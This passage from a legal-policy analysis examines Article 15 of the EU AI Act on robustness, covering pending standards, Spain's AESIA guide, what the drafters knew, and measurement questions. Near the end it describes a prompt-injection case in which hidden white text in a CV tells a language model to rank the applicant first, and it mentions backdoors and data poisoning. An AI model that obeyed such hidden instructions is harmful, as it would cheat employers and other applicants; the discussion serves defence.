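Work on measuring accuracy has gone further in some fields. A draft on evaluating computer vision, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), went to national bodies for enquiry in March 2026 and could eventually help the manufacturer of the skin-cancer classifier. ETUC describes a similar project on how to choose, apply and interpret evaluation methods for systems that process language, such as the CV-screening tool. These projects come closest so far to the measurement methodologies in Article 15(2), but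 they are part of the work on standards, and there is no evidence that Article 15(2) prompted them.

The international series ISO/IEC 24029 covers assessing the robustness of neural networks, and its part on statistical methods was at final ballot in early 2026. The European committee cannot simply adopt the series as proof of compliance, because the Commission's request lets standards for the Act build on international ones only if these are compatible with the Act's definitions and aims. The Act uses "robustness" in its own sense. A separate European draft, prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, covers resistance to attack, so the standards treat it separately from robustness, as the Commission did in Article 15.

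### A Spanish guide in the meantime

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to robustness without waiting for the European standards. The guide came out of a trial with companies and was last revised on 10 December 2025. It names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness, which was correct at the time. AESIA promises to update the guide once the EU has amended the Act.

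The guide is much more concrete than Article 15. One of its examples is a system that detects false reports to the police. The developers select equal numbers of true and false reports, change 5% of the words in each at random and check whether the system still classifies them the same way. AESIA considers it especially serious if the system labels a true report as false, because the police may then fail to investigate it properly.

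A company could run this test in an afternoon, and a system that failed it would clearly have a problem, but passing it proves less. The developers would change 10 words in a 200-word report, and if one of them is "not", the correct answer may change too. Random changes also differ from the variation in real reports, such as spelling mistakes or the style of someone who speaks little Spanish. AESIA acknowledges that such tests guarantee nothing about examples the developers did not try.

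The guide also describes one aim of robustness as preserving the accuracy a system achieved during training and testing. A provider who relied only on that sentence would rank model D above model C, because D preserves more of its accuracy. AESIA's other measures and its separate guide on accuracy make this mistake less likely. AESIA leaves thresholds to the provider, who should document them.

### The rules wait for the standards

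High-risk systems were originally due to comply with Article 15 from August 2026, or a year later if existing product laws covered them. In late 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these dates until the voluntary standards and other support were available (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025).

In the amending law of 8 July 2026, the Parliament and the Council set fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, a delay of 12 months. The missing standards were one reason for the delay.

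Fixed dates give companies more certainty, but they also mean that Article 15 could apply before the standard on robustness is finished. The company with the CV-screening tool would then have to choose its own tests and persuade an authority that they were adequate. Even a finished standard would not help immediately, because the Commission reviews each one before listing it in the Official Journal (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

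### Who decides what is good enough

One reason to leave levels to standards is that a committee can revise a standard without a new law, as with the cylinder for testing toys. For example, a minimum score on the 2019 image-damage test would have been demanding at first but far too easy for the best models of 2025.

No single accuracy level suits every use. A dermatologist who examines every patient anyway can tolerate more mistakes from a classifier than a patient can when relying on an app to decide whether to see a doctor at all. A standard for one type of product can take into account how that product is used.

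The second argument is weaker for the standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the scope of the accuracy draft as "not specific to any particular sector". A document that covers both medical photographs and job applications can explain how to choose a metric, but it can hardly set one minimum score for both. The two missed deadlines also suggest that standards on a new and disputed subject are not necessarily quick to write, although they may be quicker to revise.

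The main objection is that this leaves a partly ethical decision to unelected private bodies. Their work is also hard to follow from outside because, according to ETUC's newsletter, all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. The group writing these rules, which may affect millions of people, is fairly small, as 195 people were eligible to answer a 2025 survey of the AI committee.

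A system that follows a listed standard is presumed to comply with the law. According to the Commission, this presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which must show that the system does not comply. An authority that found a robustness standard too lenient would have to argue against a document the Commission had approved.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's supervision of the standards organisations. The Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, summarises the complaint in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission replied in detail in February 2026, and the Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* acknowledges that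 the reply clarified several aspects of the Commission's role. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. On 27 November she asked the Commission to improve transparency around the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

There are some public controls. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings, though they do not draft the text, and the Commission can refuse to list a standard that does not reflect the law. National bodies can vote a draft down, as they did with the one on quality management. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. The ruling helps people to read a finished standard, but by then it is late to influence it.

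These controls would matter most if the committee set actual levels, but it may not. The draft standard on risk management requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*. The phrase also appears in ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices, which lets the manufacturer decide the acceptable level of risk. If the robustness standard works the same way, the company selling the system will make the decision that legislators left to the standards committee.

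That would be reasonable for some choices, since the manufacturer of the skin-cancer classifier knows its product better than any committee. But the manufacturer also has an interest in choosing a level that its product already meets. A standard could limit this problem without setting a minimum score. It could require every provider to report accuracy on normal and altered data separately, describe the alterations and give the margin of error. The hospital could then see that model C is better than model D.

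## What the drafters understood about machine-learning robustness

The people who shaped Article 15 varied in what they knew about machine learning. Some members of the expert group did research in the field, and the Commission employed scientists who had studied the technology's weaknesses. The governments and the Parliament worked from the Commission's draft and left less evidence of what they knew.

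### The school bus and the ostrich

In the draft it published in 2018, the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI warned that small changes to the data can lead a neural network "to confuse a school bus with an ostrich", and that someone might use this to deceive the system. The example almost certainly comes from a 2013 experiment by Szegedy and colleagues. The group considered it necessary to limit "these adversarial situations" but called this "still an open challenge". The Commission proposed the Act more than two years later.

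In the 2019 guidelines, the group kept the example of a system mistaking a bus for an ostrich but rearranged the passage around it. "Open challenge" now refers to the difficulty of understanding why a neural network behaves as it does. The example comes afterwards, with a remark that people can exploit this vulnerability, but the group no longer describes limiting it as an unsolved problem.

This may have been an accident of editing. In the draft, the words "this is still an open challenge" followed a sentence about understanding a system's behaviour and another about limiting adversarial situations, so an editor could have taken "this" to mean either. The group added data poisoning and hostile agents to the robustness requirement in the same revision, so it had not forgotten about attacks. But it had also cut its admission that results can be hard to reproduce, so an official who read only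 the final guidelines would have missed both warnings.

In both versions the example oddly appears in a passage on explanation methods, techniques for finding out why a model gave a particular answer. Such a method might highlight the part of a photograph that most influenced the skin-cancer classifier. If an attacker has altered the photograph, the method may highlight the cancer itself, and the doctor will see nothing wrong. Even a correct explanation of the mistake would not stop the next attack. Explanations are more useful against the blue stickers in the poisoned training data, because a highlighted sticker would make a doctor suspicious.

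Hamon and colleagues, the Commission's scientists, also illustrated adversarial examples with a school bus, but did so in a section on the vulnerabilities of machine learning. They warned that explanation methods are themselves statistical tools and can be wrong.

### What else the expert group knew

Other passages in the 2018 draft suggest that somebody in the group had practical experience of testing models. The group told developers not to include images of the same person in both the training and test data. Suppose a clinic has four photographs of one patient's mole. If three are in the training data and one is in the test data, the model can get the fourth right by recognising the mole, without learning anything about cancer, and its test score will be too high. This mistake is common, but a group with no knowledge of machine learning would be unlikely to think of it.

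The group was less careful about human error. It wrote that in large enough data sets mistakes "will be diluted since correct actions usually overrun the errors", although a trace remains. This is roughly true of random mistakes. If doctors mislabel one photograph in 20 at random, there are still 19 correct labels for every wrong one. But if doctors regularly overlook a certain cancer on dark skin, a data set ten times as large contains ten times as many of the same mistake. The test labels contain it too, so the model scores well by repeating it. In the final guidelines, the group dropped the claim about dilution and asked developers to deal with such errors before training.

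Both versions warn that "traditional testing is not enough". In 2018 the group's reason was that intelligent systems are "non-deterministic", meaning they do not always give the same output for the same input. This is true of some systems, but a finished image classifier usually gives the same answer to the same photograph and is still difficult to test. One reason is the number of possible inputs. The small photographs in the CIFAR-10 test each consist of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values, so the number of different pictures has about 7,400 digits. Another reason is that nobody can write down a rule that separates all pictures of cancer from all others, so there is no specification to test the model against. The 2019 version comes closer to describing these difficulties, adding that some failures appear only when developers use sufficiently realistic data.

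The clearest evidence of what the group knew is in the introduction to its technical methods. The group wrote that some methods already existed, some needed improvement and some did not exist yet, and it gave "robustness to bias and corruption" as one example of an area that needed more research. This example concerns robustness in general, so the group evidently did not think that adversarial examples were the only unsolved part.

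### The Joint Research Centre's study

Hamon and colleagues published their study a month before the White Paper. They distinguished between models that perform poorly in conditions people consider normal and models that perform well but have hidden vulnerabilities.

They described the first fatal accident between a self-driving car and a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018, to show how unreliable AI systems still were. The system classified the pedestrian alternately as a vehicle in the other lane and as a stationary unknown object. It classified her as a bicycle 2.5 seconds before the impact, and detected that she was in the car's path 1.2 seconds before the impact. An alarm sounded, and the operator took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. Nobody had attacked the system and no part had broken, but nobody had designed it to account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crossing.

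Some of their advice on testing came from medicine. They recommended external validation, in which developers test a model on data from a different time and place. This could have revealed the skin-cancer classifier's problem with the new camera. They also warned about "spectrum bias", which occurs when the test data include too few of the difficult cases that doctors see in practice. For example, a classifier can score 95% on textbook examples and do much worse on ambiguous ones.

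They then reviewed four ways to make models more reliable:

| Remedy | How it works | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Data sanitisation | Fixed rules or a second AI system remove malicious data before training | In very important cases, a person may have to check the data |
| Robust learning | Developers train the model on known attacks or change the way it learns | Attackers find ways around new defences |
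| Extensive testing | Developers add unusual cases and damaged inputs, such as photographs with artificial fog or snow | It cannot strictly guarantee robustness |
| Formal verification | A mathematical proof shows that certain changes to an input cannot change the answer | It covers only inputs close to known ones and did not yet work for large networks |

They added that making machine learning secure from the start would probably reduce its performance. The damaged photographs in the third row come from the ImageNet test by Hendrycks and Dietterich, so at least some people in the Commission were familiar with that work well before the proposal.

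Formal verification offers the strongest assurance, and a very simple model shows how it works. Suppose a classifier takes three measurements of a photograph, a, b and c, and calculates a score:

s = 2a − b + 0.5c

It calls the photograph suspicious if s is above zero. One photograph scores 1.2. An attacker who can change each measurement by at most ε can lower the score by at most

ε × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 3.5ε

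If ε is 0.3, the attacker can lower the score by at most 1.05, and the photograph is still classified as suspicious. If ε is 0.4, the attacker can lower the score by up to 1.4, which is enough to change the classification.

The worst case is easy to calculate here because the score is a linear function of the measurements. A neural network has many layers, most of which include nonlinear steps. Researchers had approximated these steps or tracked the range of possible values from one layer to the next. The calculated range tends to widen with each layer until it includes both answers and proves nothing. Even a successful proof covers only changes of up to ε per pixel to a known photograph, and a new camera may change every pixel by more than that.

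Hamon and colleagues concluded that the rapid progress of AI should not hide "the lack of efficient measures to mitigate the risks", which were "still open problems in the scientific community". They wanted human supervision and a human final decision to remain the default for critical uses that had no safe and secure technical solution.

They also called for standard ways to assess robustness, in particular to determine a model's "field of action", the conditions in which people can rely on it. For the skin-cancer classifier, this might be adult patients photographed in good light with one of three types of camera. This description would probably be more useful to a hospital than a single score. But the study did not suggest that a standard could make an unreliable model reliable.

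### Whether the drafters used the study

No document shows that the drafters of Article 15 had read the study. The best evidence that they had is still the match between the study's three headings and the three vulnerabilities the Commission identified. The impact assessment strengthens this evidence slightly.

The European Commission's impact assessment, published with the proposal in April 2021, listed four threats specific to AI: evasion (adversarial examples), data poisoning, model extraction (building an imitation of a model to study it or steal information) and backdoors. The proposal's list omitted extraction and backdoors and included "model flaws", which the impact assessment did not list. The two lists apparently had different authors or sources, although the Commission published both on the same day.

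The impact assessment's discussion of these threats cites ENISA's report and a 2021 study of self-driving cars by ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, but not Hamon and colleagues. Officials were therefore reading the centre's work on a related subject.

The Commission clearly knew that models can fail without an attacker. It described "edge cases", in which a model fails on unexpected input because it has not generalised well from its training data, and gave the example of a self-driving car in an unusual road situation. It also acknowledged that there were no established cybersecurity standards for developers designing AI. But it did not include the scientists' warning that effective remedies were lacking. Instead, it said in a footnote that risks such as biased data and edge cases concern "primarily" systems that are "ill-designed".

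This footnote is hard to reconcile with the research. Well-designed models had failed on adversarial examples and on new photographs. Careful design reduces such failures, but it had not eliminated them. The footnote fits better with the Commission's other claim, that the requirements were already state of the art for diligent companies.

Another footnote may help to explain the Commission's optimism. It states that most AI systems at the time were rule-based, meaning that programmers had written their rules by hand. The Commission considered such systems well suited to tasks that need "high reliability and robustness". If a rule-based program ranks job applicants wrongly, a programmer can usually find and correct the faulty rule, whereas a trained model may have no single faulty part to repair. The 2021 proposal covered both kinds of system, so its robustness clause had to suit both. The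 phrase "errors, faults or inconsistencies" naturally describes what goes wrong in a rule-based program, but it is vaguer when applied to a model that fails on images from a new camera.

### The governments and the Parliament

In autumn 2021, 17 governments sent written comments on Articles 1 to 29 of the proposal, according to the Council's table of comments, *Artificial intelligence act*. They therefore had an early chance to question Article 15. A year later, the Council's position kept the article's main duties largely as the Commission had written them.

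One government, Belgium, raised the question of feasibility, though not for robustness in particular. In comments in a working paper of the Council of the European Union (2021), it suggested that operators of AI systems test the proposal itself, to improve its "actual feasibility and enforceability". This was a good idea, because if a few companies had tried to comply with the draft of Article 15, they would soon have asked how much robustness was enough.

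The Parliament's industry committee gave more thought to what was technically possible. Its opinion, published in June 2022, describes AI as "a well-developed and ready-to-use technology" in a recital on using AI in industry to meet climate goals. The committee was mainly trying to encourage investment in low-risk uses, so the phrase is poor evidence of what its members believed about robustness, even though it seems to ignore the previous decade of research on adversarial examples.

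The committee's amendments show that it had noticed that some of the Commission's requirements were absolute and had tried to make them achievable. The Commission had proposed that training data be "free of errors and complete", which is almost impossible for a set of 100,000 photographs. The committee asked for "best possible efforts" instead, and added that developers had to meet the data criteria only as far as this was technically feasible. In Article 15, it wrote that systems should be "as resilient as possible" to errors, a phrase that the full Parliament adopted a year later.

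However, the committee did not use the language of technical feasibility in Article 15. It wanted providers to implement "state-of-the-art measures" for accuracy, robustness, safety and cybersecurity, and it added "as possible" only to the clause on errors. Someone guided mainly by research on adversarial examples would have been at least as likely to soften the clause on attacks. The committee may have thought that softening it was unnecessary, because the Commission had already limited the protective measures to what was appropriate. The committee's proposed recital on the trade-off between robustness and accuracy shows that somebody involved knew at least part of the research.

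### Three ways to read the wording

The drafters may have known that robustness was an unsolved problem and deliberately chosen relative terms. Nolte, Rateike and Finck lean towards this reading when it comes to attacks. They argue that requiring measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances" acknowledges that complex models cannot resist every attack, because nobody can anticipate all attacks and attackers adapt to each defence.

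This is a sensible interpretation of the law but a weaker account of what the drafters were thinking. "Appropriate" is a common word in EU legislation. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a level of security "appropriate to the risk", whether or not a company uses AI. Article 15 also applies the word to accuracy, which developers can at least measure with well-established methods. The Commission changed "a high level of robustness" in the leaked draft to an appropriate level, which shows that somebody thought the earlier wording too strict, but the reason could have been cost as easily as science.

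"As resilient as possible" is slightly better evidence of what the drafters understood, because a legislator who thought full resilience was achievable would have had less reason to add the phrase. But it would also suit rules for aeroplanes or power stations, since no engineer can rule out every fault.

Article 8 of the Act requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when they comply with Article 15. The phrase is more likely a standard term from product law than a reference to the limits of research, since the EU's medical device rules, which are older than the expert group, also use it. Even so, it means that an authority cannot reasonably demand a defence that nobody has invented, and that it can demand more as methods improve. "Generally acknowledged" probably also means that providers need not adopt a new method that few people have checked.

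The drafters may instead have regarded robustness as ordinary engineering, though this reading fits the clause on errors much better than the one on attacks. Much of the Commission's reasoning supports it. The Commission claimed that robustness means a product "actually works", referred to "ill-designed" systems and named only one solution, redundancy. The estimate of about 40 hours' work on robustness also suggests a routine task. But if the Commission had seen robustness only as ordinary engineering, it would not have listed attacks specific to AI or recognised that developers had no established security standards to follow.

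The remaining reading is that the drafters left the difficult questions to standards. This reading has the best support, because the Commission said it wanted high-level requirements in the law and technical solutions in standards. It also fits the study's call for standard ways to assess robustness and the Parliament's attempt to involve measurement institutes.

But this reading explains how the drafters divided the work, and they could have divided it that way whether or not they knew how hard it was. Someone who considered robustness routine would expect a committee to write down existing good practice, while someone who had read Hamon and colleagues would expect it to struggle, and might want to give it more time or require stricter human supervision in the meantime. The Commission's original deadline gave the standards organisations less than two years, which suggests that it expected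 the work to be fairly routine, though the deadline may mostly reflect the need to finish before the rules applied.

The most plausible account is that the Commission's scientists and some of the experts knew that robustness was an unsolved problem, while the officials who wrote the proposal knew that AI had peculiar weaknesses. The officials seem to have thought that good companies could mostly manage these weaknesses and that standards would supply the details. Their greater optimism is an inference from the impact assessment, and individual officials may have known much more than they wrote.

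### What level is appropriate

Nolte and colleagues criticise Article 15 of the AI Act for leaving the required level of robustness unclear, since paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". They partly resolve this by reading Article 15 together with Articles 8 and 9. Under Article 8, the provider considers the system's purpose and the state of the art. Article 9 requires a balance between the Act's requirements and allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable. Because risk management continues throughout the system's life, the provider must also reconsider the level of robustness from time to time.

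The best defence of this approach is that no fixed level would suit every system. The two models that Madry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 illustrate the problem. The ordinary model did better on normal photographs, and the one trained on attacks did better on attacked ones. If p is the share of photographs that someone has attacked, the ordinary model (on the left, with accuracy in per cent) and the other are equally accurate when

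95.2(1 − p) + 3.5p = 87.3(1 − p) + 45.8p

which gives p ≈ 0.16. The model trained on attacks is therefore more accurate overall only if attackers have altered more than about 16% of the photographs. In a hospital where nurses take every picture, the ordinary model is almost certainly the better choice. An insurer that lets claimants upload their own photographs might choose differently, especially if a successful fraud costs much more than an ordinary mistake. A legislator who wrote one minimum for attacked photographs into the law would have forced the wrong model on one of them.

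This defence is limited because the articles set out what a provider should consider but not how much weight to give each factor, so two honest providers could reach very different results. Hamon and colleagues had anticipated this problem, noting in an example about detecting tumours that choosing the value at which a performance measure becomes acceptable "may turn out to be problematic". The reference to the state of the art doesn't solve it either. If the best available defence stops three attacks in four, an authority still has to decide whether that is good enough for the system to be sold, or whether the remaining risk means that nobody should use AI for the task yet.

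### What counts as consistent

Article 15(1) also requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle", and the Act defines neither word. Nolte and colleagues note that elsewhere the Act uses "lifetime", which may or may not mean the same thing. If "lifecycle" includes development, it is unclear how an unfinished system could be expected to perform at all. In their reading, Article 2(8) mostly resolves this, because it exempts systems from the requirements during testing and development, except for tests in real conditions. The word "lifecycle" may then be meant only to remind developers to think about robustness from the start.

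To interpret "consistently", they suggest looking at variance, which measures how widely a system's results spread around their average. A system whose accuracy hardly changes from month to month has low variance. They acknowledge that some variation is unavoidable and that the acceptable amount depends on the context.

Chance alone can make measured accuracy vary considerably. Suppose the manufacturer of the skin-cancer classifier checks 100 diagnoses a month against biopsies. If the true accuracy stays at 95%, the monthly figure can easily fall anywhere between 91% and 99%. With 1,000 checks a month, it would usually fall within about 1.4 points of the true value. A standard that limits variance must therefore also specify how many cases the provider has to check.

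Low variance can also hide the problem that matters most. If the clinic with the new camera supplies 5% of all photographs and accuracy there falls to 80%, overall accuracy falls only from 95% to 94.25%, which few people would notice. To find the problem, the provider would have to compare accuracy between clinics as well as between months.

The best reply to the criticism is that a court can give "consistently" its ordinary meaning, because a system must also maintain an appropriate level of performance, so one that is reliably bad does not comply. For most systems, a sensible rule would be that accuracy should not fall noticeably below the figure in the instructions for use, in any setting for which the provider sold the system. Article 15 allows a standard to include this rule but does not include it itself.

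### Systems and models

The Act regulates whole AI systems, while researchers usually test models. Besides a model, a system can include sensors, databases, a user interface and programs that process the model's inputs and outputs. Nolte and colleagues ask whether a provider can rely on research about models to show that its system complies. They conclude that the provider has to assess each component and then combine the results into a judgement on the system.

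There are good reasons to regulate the whole system rather than only the model. A hospital uses the whole product, and some of the most effective protections are outside the model, such as a limit on uploads or a doctor who checks uncertain cases. If the law applied only to models, these protections would not count towards compliance. Providers might then train their models on attacks even when a cheaper measure would protect patients better.

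The Arizona accident shows why combining the results is hard. The system eventually recognised that the pedestrian was in the car's path, the alarm went off, and the human operator took the wheel. Separate tests of the three might have shown that each could do its job. But a car travelling at 60 km/h covers 20 metres in 1.2 seconds, which leaves very little time for a person to hear an alarm, understand it and react. Only a test of the whole system, including the operator, would have measured whether that was enough time. Nolte and colleagues therefore want machine-learning specialists to work with engineers and with researchers who study how people use computers.

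Assessing every component is also difficult for a company that did not build them all. The company with the CV-screening tool can test how its tool ranks applicants, but it cannot inspect its supplier's language model. Sending the model thousands of altered CVs would reveal some weaknesses, but it would probably miss a backdoor that responds only to one rare phrase.

The distinction between system and model also affects which rules apply to a weakness, because paragraph 5 has an extra sentence on vulnerabilities specific to AI. Nolte and colleagues propose treating a vulnerability as specific to AI if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with a program that follows fixed rules. An applicant who hides white text in a CV could exploit both kinds of weakness. A simple program that counts keywords would also read the hidden text, so a long list of invisible qualifications could fool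 it, and that weakness belongs to the system. But the keyword counter would ignore a hidden instruction to rank the applicant first, whereas a language model might follow it, so only the second trick is specific to AI. A filter that removes invisible text would stop both, and the provider could install it without changing the model.
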